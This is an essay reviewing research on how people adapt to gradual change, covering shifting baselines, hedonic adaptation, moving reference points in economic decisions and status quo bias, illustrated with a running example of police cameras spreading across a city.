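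"Adaptation" can mean that people's expectations adjust or that their wellbeing recovers, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In this result, only expectations adjusted. If wellbeing had recovered too, a government could treat the lack of comment as a sign that people were coping. But the weather still made people feel worse after they had stopped talking about it. In the city with police cameras on 40 streets, residents might also stop mentioning the cameras while still feeling uneasy as they walk past them. A poll that asked whether the number of cameras was about right could miss this unease.

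However, people can post about the weather without asking for a policy. Moore and colleagues made a first attempt at linking the two, and found that belief in climate change was related to how far a county's temperatures departed from the moving baseline, even after they allowed for warming since the 1980s. They say this needs more work. Their data cover Twitter users and average temperatures, and people may not get used to floods, storms or wildfires so easily. The data also describe counties rather than individuals, so they can't show whether people have forgotten the weather of the 1980s or remember it but no longer expect it.

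The shift is still strikingly fast. Eight years is short enough for the baseline to move among people who were already adults when the change began, without a new generation replacing the old one.

### Bringing back the comparison

Records of the past should help people who judge by recent experience, but many of them start too late. Most schemes that monitor wildlife in Europe began late in the twentieth century, when human pressure had already reached more than half its present level. Soga and Gaston note this in their earlier review and add that there is no single correct baseline. Alleway and colleagues argue that choosing an earlier state as the standard can itself be a political act, because colonial governments used the idea of untouched nature to justify taking land from Indigenous people who had long managed it.

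Older records can still change what people aim for. Historical research showed that southern Australia once had extensive oyster reefs, which almost nobody alive knew. According to Alleway and colleagues, the finding helped justify public spending on restoration, and more than 40 projects to rebuild shellfish reefs in five states were due by 2023.

People's reactions also depend on how the record is presented. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed participants equivalent warming trends either as a gradual series, such as a town's average winter temperatures, or as yes-or-no data, such as whether the town's lake froze each winter. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no data rated the impact of climate change about 0.4 standard deviations higher, a small to moderate effect.

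Follow-up experiments suggested that this happens because yes-or-no data seem to make a gradual change look sudden. A run of winters with ice, followed by a run mostly without it, looks like an abrupt break even though the underlying warming was gradual. The viewers of the cartoon videos also noticed a colour change far more often when it happened quickly.

A campaigner could do the same with the police cameras. The number of cameras rises smoothly and may never look alarming, but the answer to "Can you walk from your home to the station without being filmed?" changes from yes to no on a particular day. The yes-or-no version makes the change easier to see, but people may then wrongly believe that it happened all at once. Liu and colleagues collected ratings during the experiment, so the results do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it would lead anyone to demand a different policy.

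## How far people get used to lasting changes

Americans stopped posting about unusual temperatures within a few years, but the weather still put them in a worse mood. Researchers have followed large numbers of people through marriage, bereavement, job loss and disability, and found that how far people return to their usual level of happiness depends heavily on what happened. For much of the late twentieth century, psychologists thought that people returned to roughly that level after almost anything, and would have expected the Americans' mood to recover too. If they had been right, a government could make life permanently worse in some respect and nobody would feel any worse a few years later.

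### The level that feels neutral

The idea that people get used to lasting changes began with research on perception. In 1948 the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge each new stimulus against an adaptation level, the level that feels neutral. He calculated it as a weighted geometric mean of past stimuli. Someone who has lifted weights of 1, 2 and 4 kg, all counting equally, has an adaptation level of 2 kg (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), so a 3 kg weight feels heavy. If they then lift 16 kg, the level rises to about 3.4 kg and the same 3 kg weight feels light.

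Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe how Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea of adaptation to happiness in 1971. A pay rise is pleasant because it exceeds what a person is used to, but they soon get used to it, and only another rise would please them again. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. They thought people also compare themselves with others, so a rise might not please someone whose colleagues still earn more. The theory implies that no policy can make a population lastingly happier, and the economist Richard Easterlin seemed to confirm this in 1974 when he found that national happiness had stayed flat while incomes rose.

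Set-point theory predicts the same return, but because temperament pulls a person's feelings back to an inborn level, whether or not their standards change. In a 1996 twin study, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated that about 80% of the stable part of people's wellbeing is heritable, and suggested that trying to be happier may be as futile as trying to be taller. High heritability does not prove that feelings return to an inborn level, since even identical twins tend to differ in wellbeing, and events may explain part of the difference.

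Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein put the moving standard into two equations in 1999:

ALₜ = aXₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)ALₜ₋₁

uₜ = c + f(Xₜ − ALₜ)

A person's feeling, u, depends on the gap between their circumstances, X, and their adaptation level, AL, plus a constant c for anything that is good or bad in itself. The rate of adaptation, a, is between 0 and 1. Suppose traffic noise rises once by 10 units and stays there, and a is a half per year. The gap is 5 units after one year, 2.5 after two and about 0.3 after five. As the gap closes, people's feelings settle close to c. If c is negative, the noise goes on bothering them even once they are used to its level. Such a lasting effect would fit the Twitter results.

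Frederick and Loewenstein also described desensitisation, in which people become less responsive to differences of any size. If the number of streets with police cameras rose from 20 to 40 and residents' adaptation level rose with it, they would mind a further increase to 60 about as much as they had minded the first. Desensitised residents would hardly react to an increase to 60 or a cut back to 20. Psychologists disagree about whether desensitisation counts as adaptation.

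### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study in which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than the controls, but their average was above the midpoint of the scale, and Brickman and colleagues emphasised that they were happier than one might have expected. Many psychologists took the study to mean that people get used to anything.

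The evidence for adaptation was much weaker than that. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) recalculated the gap in happiness between the accident victims and the control group and got about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) If happiness follows a bell curve, the average person in the control group was happier than about 77% of the victims. Reviews of later studies also found moderate to large gaps for people with spinal cord injuries, but many of those studies appeared in rehabilitation journals that psychologists rarely cited.

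Most people score above the midpoint of a happiness scale, so a score above it isn't evidence of recovery. In an international survey from around 2000, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy. The victims were happier than outsiders expected, but that may only mean that outsiders guess badly.

The lottery study could easily have missed a real gain in happiness. With 22 people in each group, the winners would have needed to be about 0.6 standard deviations happier for the difference to reach statistical significance. Brickman and colleagues also had no record of how happy anyone was before the win or the accident.

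### Following the same people for years

Panel studies solve this last problem by interviewing the same people every year, including before and after some of them marry, lose a job or fall ill. The German Socio-Economic Panel has done this since 1984. Lucas (2007), in *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being*, summarises his and others' findings from that panel and a British one. The table shows how average life satisfaction, people's rating of their life as a whole, changed over time.

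| Event | At first | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Rises | Back to the earlier level within about two years |
| Death of a spouse | Falls sharply | Within about 0.15 points of the earlier level, on an 11-point scale, after seven or eight years |
| Divorce | Falls | Still lower |
| Losing a job | Falls | Still lower, even after finding work again |
| Severe disability | Falls by more than a standard deviation | Hardly any recovery |

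Disability provides the clearest evidence against full adaptation. Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before they became disabled and seven years afterwards. Those with an official rating of 100% disability were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before, a larger gap than in the 1978 study.

Researchers disagree about how far people adapt to divorce and job loss. Luhmann and Intelisano, drawing on later reviews, conclude that the average person adapts to divorce within a few years, faster than to bereavement. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, found that Germans adapted to being laid off, but saw little evidence that men adapted to unemployment. This may be because a layoff is a single event, often followed by a new job, whereas unemployment continues. That would not explain the earlier finding that some people stayed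 less satisfied after finding work.

Whether people seem to adapt fully to marriage depends on what their satisfaction is compared with. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study that matched people who married with similar people who stayed single. The married people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction, consistent with the hedonic treadmill. But the single people's satisfaction fell over the same years, so the married people were probably still better off than if they had stayed single. A person's own past can be a misleading baseline if things would have changed anyway. Similarly, residents who feel no better after ten years of a policy may have avoided a decline.

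People also differ widely around these averages. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years and found that the average person moved back towards their earlier level after a change in marital status, but many individuals did not. After marriage, roughly 30% had a lasting change of between half a point and a full point, and another 32% had a change of more than a point. Some of these changes were upwards and others downwards, so the average change was near zero. Yap, Anusic and Lucas used the British panel to test whether personality explained such differences, but people's traits did not consistently predict how they responded to stressful events.

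How much people recover may also depend on what the researcher asks. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight family and work events. For most events, they found stronger and more consistent effects on how people evaluate their lives than on how they feel from day to day. Someone may therefore be as cheerful as before a change and still think it made their life worse.

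### Winning the lottery, up to 22 years later

The best evidence on sudden wealth now comes from a much larger study of lottery winners than the 1978 one. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players within groups where chance alone decided the size of the prize, so winners of large and small prizes should have been equally happy beforehand.

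Each $100,000 won after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is small, but it is about what the differences in satisfaction between richer and poorer people would predict if the winner spread the money over 20 years. The 1978 study had little chance of detecting such a gain, because if the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a study of that size would have needed winners of about $1.6 million each.

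The gain in life satisfaction did not fade, and was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000 among players who had won at least 11 years before the survey. One reason may be that the money lasted, since earlier research showed that Swedish winners spend their prizes slowly. The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction, and could be zero. Satisfaction with personal finances rose most, by 0.067 standard deviations, but this gain was smaller among people who had won longer ago, as the treadmill theory predicts.

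The survey didn't cover the first five years after a win, so it can't show how much of the initial joy had already faded. The timing of the wins also wasn't random, so early winners may have differed from late ones in other ways.

### Conditions that keep people's attention

Noise and chronic pain are the usual examples of conditions that people do not get used to. One explanation is that people keep noticing them. Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler argued that a change affects wellbeing for as long as people think about it, and that most changes lose their novelty. The owner of a new car soon stops thinking about it, but a lorry that passes the bedroom window at night wakes the sleeper each time. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert added that people keep thinking about events until they have made sense of them.

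These theories are plausible, but Diener and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that nobody had rigorously tested whether attention predicts who adapts to what. They also thought the theories had trouble explaining why job loss seems to affect people even after their unemployment ends. An older explanation is that the nervous system responds less to anything constant, just as people stop noticing a smell. That could be part of the answer, but an automatic process should work much the same way in everyone, and the panels showed large differences between people who had been through the same event.

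If the attention theory is right, people will get used to some forms of surveillance more easily than others. A camera on a lamp post does nothing that a passer-by would notice, so it may stop bothering people soon after it goes up. A police officer who asks the same people for identification every week interrupts them each time, and they could resent it for years. Organisations that want to avoid complaints would then do best with constant, silent measures, even if these are more intrusive.

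### Ratings that change while feelings stay the same

Most of this evidence depends on people's ratings of their own lives, and people may change how they use the scale. Suppose a cyclist rates her life 8 out of 10, then loses the use of her legs in an accident and rates it 4. Five years later she rates it 7. She may feel nearly as well as she did before the accident. Or she may now use 10 to mean the best life she can imagine in a wheelchair, and feel no better than when she answered 4. This change in how people use the scale, called rescaling, would make them seem to have adapted when they have not.

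Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s that people judge an experience partly by where it falls between the worst and the best they have known. This gives a reason to expect people to get used to lasting changes. If an accident becomes the worst thing someone has known, an ordinary day afterwards ranks higher than it used to. The theory leaves open whether the day feels better or people only rate it higher.

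Rescaling casts most doubt on apparent recoveries. Widows' ratings climbed back over seven or eight years, but part of the climb could be a change in what the numbers meant to them. Rescaling casts much less doubt on the disability result, because ratings there barely recovered. If disabled people had lowered their idea of a 10, their real loss would be greater than 1.20 standard deviations. Similarly, if lottery winners had developed more expensive ideas of a perfect life, they would rate their lives too low, and the true effect of the money would be larger than the survey estimate.

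Lindqvist and colleagues also tested whether the gain in life satisfaction could disappear if the steps on the scale were unequal. Going from 2 to 3, for example, might be a much bigger improvement than going from 7 to 8. To cancel the gain, the difference between the least satisfied 0.1% and the least satisfied 1% would have to be more than 100 times the difference between the 10th percentile and the 99.9th, which is hard to believe. But this check assumes that winners and other players use the same scale, so it would not detect a change in what winners meant by an 8.

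A more direct test would ask people to rate the same past year twice, once before the event and once after it. If an injured person rated that year higher after the injury, their scale would have shifted, unless their memory of the year had changed, as it did for some residents of Harbin. Researchers can also avoid asking for ratings, as Moore and colleagues did when they scored the mood of Twitter posts.

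### Feeling better and still wanting change

A widow whose life satisfaction has recovered would usually still rather have her husband back, so recovery does not show that a person's preferred level (P*) has moved. Residents might be as content with cameras on 40 streets as they were with cameras on 20, and still choose 20 if offered the choice. They would no longer feel the daily irritation that would push them to ask for it. Evidence about wellbeing mainly shows how strongly people feel a gap between the actual level and P*, and only indirectly whether there is a gap.

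The speed of recovery also varies too much between life events to be applied to politics. As a rough illustration, suppose that nine-tenths of the initial effect disappears within two years of a wedding and within eight years of a spouse's death. In Frederick and Loewenstein's equation, the rate a would then be about 0.68 a year for marriage, 0.25 for widowhood, and close to zero for severe disability. A government that assumed the marriage rate would expect resentment of a new policy to vanish before the next election, while one that assumed the disability rate would expect it to last indefinitely. None of these studies measured how people respond to a policy, so they offer no basis for choosing between the two rates.

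Differences between countries suggest that people do not fully get used to bad government. Diener and colleagues report that a country's wealth and human rights record strongly predict its citizens' average wellbeing, even though many of these conditions had lasted for years. If people adapted completely, citizens of a long-established dictatorship would be about as happy as citizens of a long-established democracy. These are correlations, and countries may differ in how people answer survey questions.

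The life events in the panels are also a limited guide to slow change, because each happened at a particular time. Frederick and Loewenstein suggested that people may get used to a single loss, such as a bereavement or a stable medical condition, more easily than to a condition that keeps getting worse. If the same is true of policies, a series of small declines could leave people unhappier than one large decline that then stopped, even if they noticed each step less.

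## Reference points in economic choice

Economists can watch what people do after a loss, such as whether they search harder for work or drive a taxi for another hour, instead of asking them to rate their lives. These choices depend partly on the reference point, the level against which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses.

The idea of a reference point comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They argued that people judge outcomes by comparison as well as by total wealth or consumption, which economists had usually assumed was what people cared about. A person with $50,000 feels differently about it if they had $60,000 yesterday than if they had $40,000. People also dislike a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006) note in *Reference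 Point Adaptation* that in most research a loss has 2 to 2.5 times the effect of an equal gain.

Kahneman and Tversky did not specify whether the reference point stays fixed or shifts as conditions change. If someone's monthly pay falls by $10 every month for five years, by the end they will feel a loss of $600 a month if their reference point is fixed, but hardly any loss if it follows their pay.

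### Judging by what one expected

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get. Their formula has two parts:

u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r)

Here c is what a person gets and r is the reference point. The first part, m(c), is the ordinary benefit of having the money or goods. The second, n(c|r), is the extra pleasure or pain of doing better or worse than r. In the simplest version it is η × (m(c) − m(r)) for a gain and η × k × (m(c) − m(r)) for a loss. η is the weight people put on gains and losses, and k, which is greater than 1, is how many times more heavily losses count than gains.

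Suppose an employee's monthly pay drops from $3,000 to $2,700. Let each dollar be worth one unit of ordinary benefit, with η = 1 and k = 3. Each dollar of surprise loss then subtracts four units and each dollar of surprise gain adds two, so losses count double, which is at the low end of the usual estimates. The table shows how much this cut hurts, depending on what the employee expected.

| Expected pay | Ordinary loss | Added sense of loss | Total |
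|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| An even chance of $3,000 or $2,700 | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| $2,700 for certain | 300 | 0 | 300 |

A fully expected cut hurts a quarter as much as a completely unexpected one. In the middle row, the employee compares the $2,700 with both outcomes they thought possible and feels a loss relative to only one.

The same reasoning explains how people can feel a loss when they have lost nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 experiences $50,000 as a loss, even if it makes them richer than before. A voter who expected little of a leader may likewise be hard to disappoint.

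Expectations can also change how much people are willing to give up for something. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper. With η and k as above, she would pay up to $200 if she had been sure of buying them, because going without would feel like a loss. If she had been sure of not buying them, she would pay at most $50, because the spending would feel like a loss. If public services work the same way, people who expect to keep a local library will fight harder for it than people who never expected to have one.

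In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, new expectations take time to become the reference point. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a promised $100 is not coming will change their beliefs at once but still feel the loss. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory does not specify how much notice people need, which is left to judgement.

Advance notice of a loss may also move the pain forward instead of removing it. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin extend the model so that people feel good or bad when their beliefs about their future consumption change, and bad news hurts more than good news pleases. An employee who learns in January that their pay will be cut in December would then feel bad in January.

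### Job seekers in Hungary

Other economists think that people compare the present with their own recent past, whatever they expected. DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2016), in *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, tested this using a change in Hungary's unemployment benefits. In their model, the reference point is a person's average income over the last N periods:

r = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Here y₁ is income in the most recent period, y₂ income in the one before, and so on. A laid-off worker's reference point starts close to their old wage, so living on benefits feels like a large loss and they search hard for a job. As months on benefits lower the average, the loss feels smaller and they search less.

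Until November 2005, Hungarians with a long enough work record received a constant unemployment benefit for 270 days, followed by a lower payment. The reform raised the benefit for the first 90 days and lowered it for the next 180. DellaVigna and colleagues studied higher earners, for whom the total over 270 days and the payment afterwards stayed about the same. They compared people who claimed between February and October 2005 with people who claimed in the same months of 2006.

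After day 270, both groups received the same payments and had the same prospects, so a standard model of job search predicts that they would find work at almost the same rate. But people under the old rules had just suffered a bigger drop in income, and those still unemployed found jobs at a higher rate than those in the other group from shortly before day 270 until about day 360. The bigger drop seems to have caused the difference.

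The average that best fitted these patterns covered the previous 167 days, with a standard error of 9, or 188 days under different assumptions about how impatient people are. With η set to 1, the estimate of k was about 4.5, which implies that a small permanent cut in income hurts about 5.5 times as much at first as it does once the reference point has adjusted.

A reference point fixed at the old wage fitted the data poorly because it cannot explain why people search less as time passes. A reference point based on expectations formed one period earlier also fitted poorly, because claimants knew when their benefits would fall and so would have had little reason to feel a larger loss for months afterwards.

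The six-month span depends on the form of the model. When DellaVigna and colleagues assumed that older income fades gradually instead of dropping out after a fixed time, the model fit the data about as well, but the reference point closed half the gap to the new income in about 35 days. That version also required workers to be implausibly impatient.

A model without reference points fitted the main data better if it allowed some people to respond extremely strongly to benefits. But under this model, a 10% rise in welfare payments would make these people stop looking for work, and the model predicted the effects of an earlier reform worse than the reference-point model did.

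For *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers in Germany*, DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues surveyed 6,349 unemployed Germans about their job search twice a week for four months. The same people searched harder as their benefits were about to run out and less afterwards. This fits a moving reference point, but it also fits a model in which searching becomes harder or easier the longer someone is out of work.

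### Taxi drivers in New York

Taxi drivers' reference points seem to move within a single day. Economists have debated since the 1990s whether New York drivers stop work when they reach a daily income target. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used records of over 170 million trips in 2013 to test whether drivers' decisions to stop depend on when in the shift they earned their money.

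About 13% of drivers who finished a trip after 8.5 hours of work ended their shift then. If they had earned 10% (about $26) more than usual that day, their chance of stopping rose by 3%. If all the extra money had come in the last hour, the chance rose by 10%, to between 14% and 15%. Extra money from the first four hours had little or no effect.

A fixed daily target can't explain this, because $26 would bring a driver just as close to the target whenever they earned it. A reference point that adjusted immediately can't explain it either, because drivers would never be ahead of their target. Thakral and Tô propose that the reference point starts at the income a driver expects for the day and then moves part of the way towards their updated expectation after each trip. This has the same form as Frederick and Loewenstein's equation for the adaptation level. Thakral and Tô estimate that the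 reference point adjusts to about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four hours.

Drivers who earn more might also have worked harder and be more tired. To check this, Thakral and Tô used the speed of nearby taxis to isolate extra income that came from light traffic. They still found a strong effect of recent earnings, though the estimate was less precise. Selection is harder to rule out, because drivers who keep going after a bad hour may have had more energy that day, which could produce a similar pattern without any reference point.

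Taxi drivers' reference points adjusted within hours, Hungarian job seekers' within months, and Americans' sense of normal weather over years. People may adjust faster when they face the same decision more often, but the settings also differ in how much was at stake and how closely people paid attention. Nobody has estimated how long people take to adjust to a public policy.

### Gains sink in faster than losses

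The Hungarian and New York studies used a single speed of adjustment for good and bad surprises. To test whether the speeds differ, Arkes and colleagues gave finance students at Ohio State University short stories about shares. In one version, students imagined buying a share at $30 and being delighted a month later to find it at $36. They then named the price that would make them just as happy this month. If their reference point was still $30, the answer should be $36, and if it had moved to $36, the answer should be $42. The average answer from 138 students was $40.24, so the reference point had moved up by $4.24, or 71% of the gain.

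In the other version the share fell from $30 to $24, and students named the price that would make them just as sad as that fall had. The average of 141 answers was $21.49. Their reference point had therefore moved down by only $2.51, or 42% of the loss.

Arkes and colleagues suggest that people update their reference points in the way that feels best. Accepting a gain as the new normal lets them enjoy the next gain in full, while accepting a loss means they will feel the next loss in full. People also find it pleasant to close a mental account at a gain and painful to close one at a loss. When the students imagined selling the share and buying it back at the same price, which should close the account, the reference point moved further, by $5.84 after the gain and $3.07 after the loss.

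These are imaginary shares, and the calculation assumes that a dollar above or below the reference point feels the same wherever the reference point is. But the difference between gains and losses also appeared in experiments with real money. In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2007), Arkes and colleagues found this difference in China, Korea and the United States, although the Asian participants adapted more overall than the Americans.

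If people respond to policy in the same way, slow deterioration should be harder to get used to than slow improvement. Temporary improvements could also leave people dissatisfied. Suppose a government raises a monthly benefit by $60 and later reverses the increase. If recipients' reference point rose by 71% of the increase, to about $43 above the original level, they would feel about $43 worse off even though their benefit is the same as it was at the start.

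In *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2011) also used share prices to find out which past prices matter most. They showed people sequences of prices and asked at what selling price they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. The first and last prices influenced the answers most.

This finding matters for slow change because a moving average eventually gives little or no weight to the starting level. If the first price keeps some weight, the gap between the reference point and the present level grows as long as the change continues. Suppose the reference point is one-third the starting level and two-thirds the present level (weights chosen only for illustration). A person whose monthly pay has fallen by $600 over five years then feels $200 worse off, however slowly the pay fell.

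The starting point also differs from person to person. Someone who buys a share at $24 has never owned it at $30, much like the newcomers in the Harbin survey.

### Laboratory tests of the expectations theory

Outside the laboratory, people's expectations and past experiences usually change together, so economists have tried to separate them in experiments. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) paid people to count zeros in tables for as long as they liked. Participants knew that chance would decide whether they received their earnings or a fixed sum, which was €3 for some and €7 for others. The fixed sum did not affect the pay per table, but people with the higher sum worked longer, and many participants stopped when their earnings matched their fixed sum. They seem to have treated the amount they might receive as a reference point, as the theory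 predicts.

Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, gave people an item and varied their chances of being able to exchange it for another. If expectations set the reference point, those who were almost certain to keep the item should have become more attached to it. Heffetz and List found little sign of this. Thakral and Tô list several other experiments on each side.

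Heffetz argued in 2021 that knowing the probability of an outcome isn't enough to move the reference point, and that people need a "sense of internalization", meaning that the new expectation has to sink in. This would help to explain the conflicting results, because participants in experiments usually learn the odds only minutes before they choose. Thakral and Tô similarly point out that tests of the theory have to assume how quickly a reference point moves, and that a wrong assumption can hide a real effect. But unless researchers separately measure whether expectations have sunk in, they could attribute almost any negative result to expectations that had not.

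### Announced and unannounced losses

The theories disagree about whether it matters that people know a slow loss is coming. The table applies them to the employee whose monthly pay falls by $10 every month for five years, assuming the employee sees each payslip.

| What sets the reference point | Employer announces the whole plan at the start | Employer announces nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recent expectations | Bad news at the start, then no sense of loss as the cuts arrive | A $10 surprise each month, until the employee learns to expect the next cut |
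| Average pay over the last six months | A steady gap of $35 | A steady gap of $35 |
| One-third starting pay, two-thirds present pay | A gap that reaches $200 after five years | The same |

The gap is $35 because the average pay of the last six months equals the pay of three and a half months ago. If the employer had cut pay by the whole $600 at once, the gap would have been $600 in the first month, $500 in the second and so on, until it disappeared in the seventh. The monthly gaps add up to $2,100 in both cases. So if the pain is proportional to the gap, a slow cut hurts as much in total as a sudden one, but the pain in any one month is small.

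Prospect theory also holds that the first dollars of a loss hurt more than later ones. If so, the slow cut would hurt more in total than the sudden one, which fits Frederick and Loewenstein's suggestion about conditions that keep getting worse. But if people complain only when the gap is large in a given month, they would complain about the sudden cut and might not complain about the slow one.

An announcement can still change what people do when their reference point depends on the past. Hungarian job seekers knew when their benefits would fall, and they found work faster as the date approached. Someone who knows the whole five-year plan can add up the $600 and look for another job, or organise colleagues against the plan, before most of the loss has happened.

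If expectations set the reference point, opponents of announced cuts have the best chance of stopping them if they act soon after the announcement. Once people expect the lower level, each cut will seem normal when it arrives, and campaigners will have to persuade them that they have lost something.

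## Accepting what already exists

People who have got used to lower pay would usually still take the old salary back. But if the preferred level (P*) also shifts, public opinion is less able to correct policy, because even people who know exactly what has changed would not want to undo it.

### Preferring the present option

In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser described status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. In one of their experiments, people imagined inheriting a large sum and chose among several investments. Some read that they had inherited cash, and others that most of the money was already in one of the investments. People were more likely to choose an investment if most of the money was already in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in health insurance choices at Harvard University, where long-serving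 staff were less likely than new staff to have joined the newer plans.

Keeping an existing arrangement can be sensible, because switching takes effort and a new plan may turn out worse in ways nobody foresaw. Loss aversion also makes people reluctant to change. But people can have any of these reasons without thinking that the existing arrangement is better. A resident might oppose taking down the cameras on 40 streets because removal costs money, and still think that the city should have stopped at 20.

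The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall argue that people also treat the existence of something as evidence that it is good. *The Existence Bias* (2009), which they wrote with Jennifer Pattershall, reports that people rated an existing state of affairs more favourably than an alternative, and found a shape more attractive when they believed it was common. In related experiments, people thought better of acupuncture the longer they believed it had been in use. Long use is some evidence of quality, since people tend to abandon what does not work. But when a policy grows slowly, people can give its recent additions credit for the age of the original. A city that put up its first cameras 15 years ago can describe the whole network as long established, although most of the cameras may be new.

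How common a behaviour is may affect what people think others accept more than what they accept themselves. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants read about imaginary cities where either many people occasionally did something or one person did it often. They rated the behaviour as slightly more acceptable when many people did it (0.64 against 0.61, on a scale where bad behaviours averaged 0.13 and good ones 0.96). The difference was larger when they judged how acceptable the city's inhabitants would find it (0.72 against 0.62). Their own judgements shifted mainly for behaviours that were neither good nor bad. As cameras become common, residents might therefore still dislike them but conclude that other people accept them.

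In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias. For example, residents of a city with cameras on 40 streets might object to increasing the number to 50. If they also object to reducing it to 30, they should be able to explain why the current number is best. The cost of removing cameras would be a good reason, but being used to 40 would not.

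### The day a policy takes effect

If people judge existing things more kindly, their opinion of a policy should improve when it takes effect. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested this by surveying people just before and just after an expected change became real. She thinks people rationalise what they feel stuck with, playing up its good side so they mind it less.

Her first study concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 others the following week. The later group was more positive about the ban. The groups were small and contained different people, so they may have differed from the start.

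The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. They first estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Of these, 127 answered again two days before the ban and gave similar estimates. The other 121 answered two days after it began, and said they had smoked less in those places than they had first reported. Laurin measured memory here, not approval. Someone who believes they hardly ever smoked on patios has little reason to object to a ban, and she concluded that the smokers had adjusted their memories to make the law less upsetting.

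For the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his inauguration in January 2017, and again in the three days after it. After the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. Opinion also improved among people who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration and those who said they had learned nothing new about him. This is the strongest of the three studies because Laurin questioned the same people each time.

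Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy begins overestimate how much opposition it will meet. That may be true for the first few days, but none of her surveys ran past about a week after the change, and people may resist for much longer. For *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Stavrova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 623 Americans seven times, from three weeks before Trump's second victory to 16 weeks after it. Supporters of the losing side trusted institutions less after the result, and their trust was still lower up to four months later, while Republicans' trust rose.

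Both results can be right. Laurin's first survey took place after Trump won, so Democrats could have warmed to him slightly at the inauguration and still felt worse than before the election. Stavrova and colleagues also measured trust and wellbeing, not opinions of the president.

It is unclear how Laurin's findings apply to gradual change, because she studied changes that began on a known date. When a city adds cameras over ten years, they are installed on different days, and most residents never learn when. If people rationalise every small addition, the number of cameras they prefer could rise with the number installed. If they rationalise only after a noticeable event, a slow change would not lead them to do so, though it might not provoke much opposition either.

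### Stockholm's congestion charge

People may also come to like a policy because it works. Stockholm charged drivers to cross into and out of its centre during a trial from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. According to Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who worked on the scheme, roughly a third of residents supported the charge shortly before the trial, and just over half did while it was running. In a referendum in September 2006, about 53% of the city's voters chose to keep it. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and by 2011 about 70% were in favour.

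Approval would rise in this way whether people had learned that the charge reduced traffic or had simply got used to paying it. The two explanations lead to different predictions in other circumstances.

| | If people learn from results | If people accept whatever exists |
|---|---|---|
| When approval rises | Once they see the effects | As soon as the policy begins |
| If the policy works badly | Approval falls | Approval still rises |
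| If the policy ends | They still approve of it | Approval fades, because its absence is now normal |

The timing of Laurin's results fits the second column, since people learn little about a president in three days. The most useful evidence from Stockholm is the referendum, held seven weeks after the trial ended, when the city had no charge. A bias towards what exists should therefore have favoured voting no, but a narrow majority voted yes. This suggests that many voters had learned something from the trial, though some may still have thought of the charge as normal.

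People can also learn that a policy works and still find that it doesn't suit them. City residents got quieter streets, but many commuters from outside paid the charge, and most of the surrounding municipalities that held their own votes opposed it. Learning is a weaker explanation for the later rise in support to about 70%, because the main effects on traffic were visible by 2006. Habit and politics may both have contributed. The new national government kept the charge, which parties in the government had opposed, and promised to spend the revenue on roads, giving drivers a reason to support it.

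Some policies become less popular after they begin. Britain's poll tax, a flat charge on each adult, reached England and Wales in 1990. It provoked riots and mass refusal to pay, and the government replaced it three years later. People who thought the tax unfair and had to pay it did not come to accept it just because it existed.

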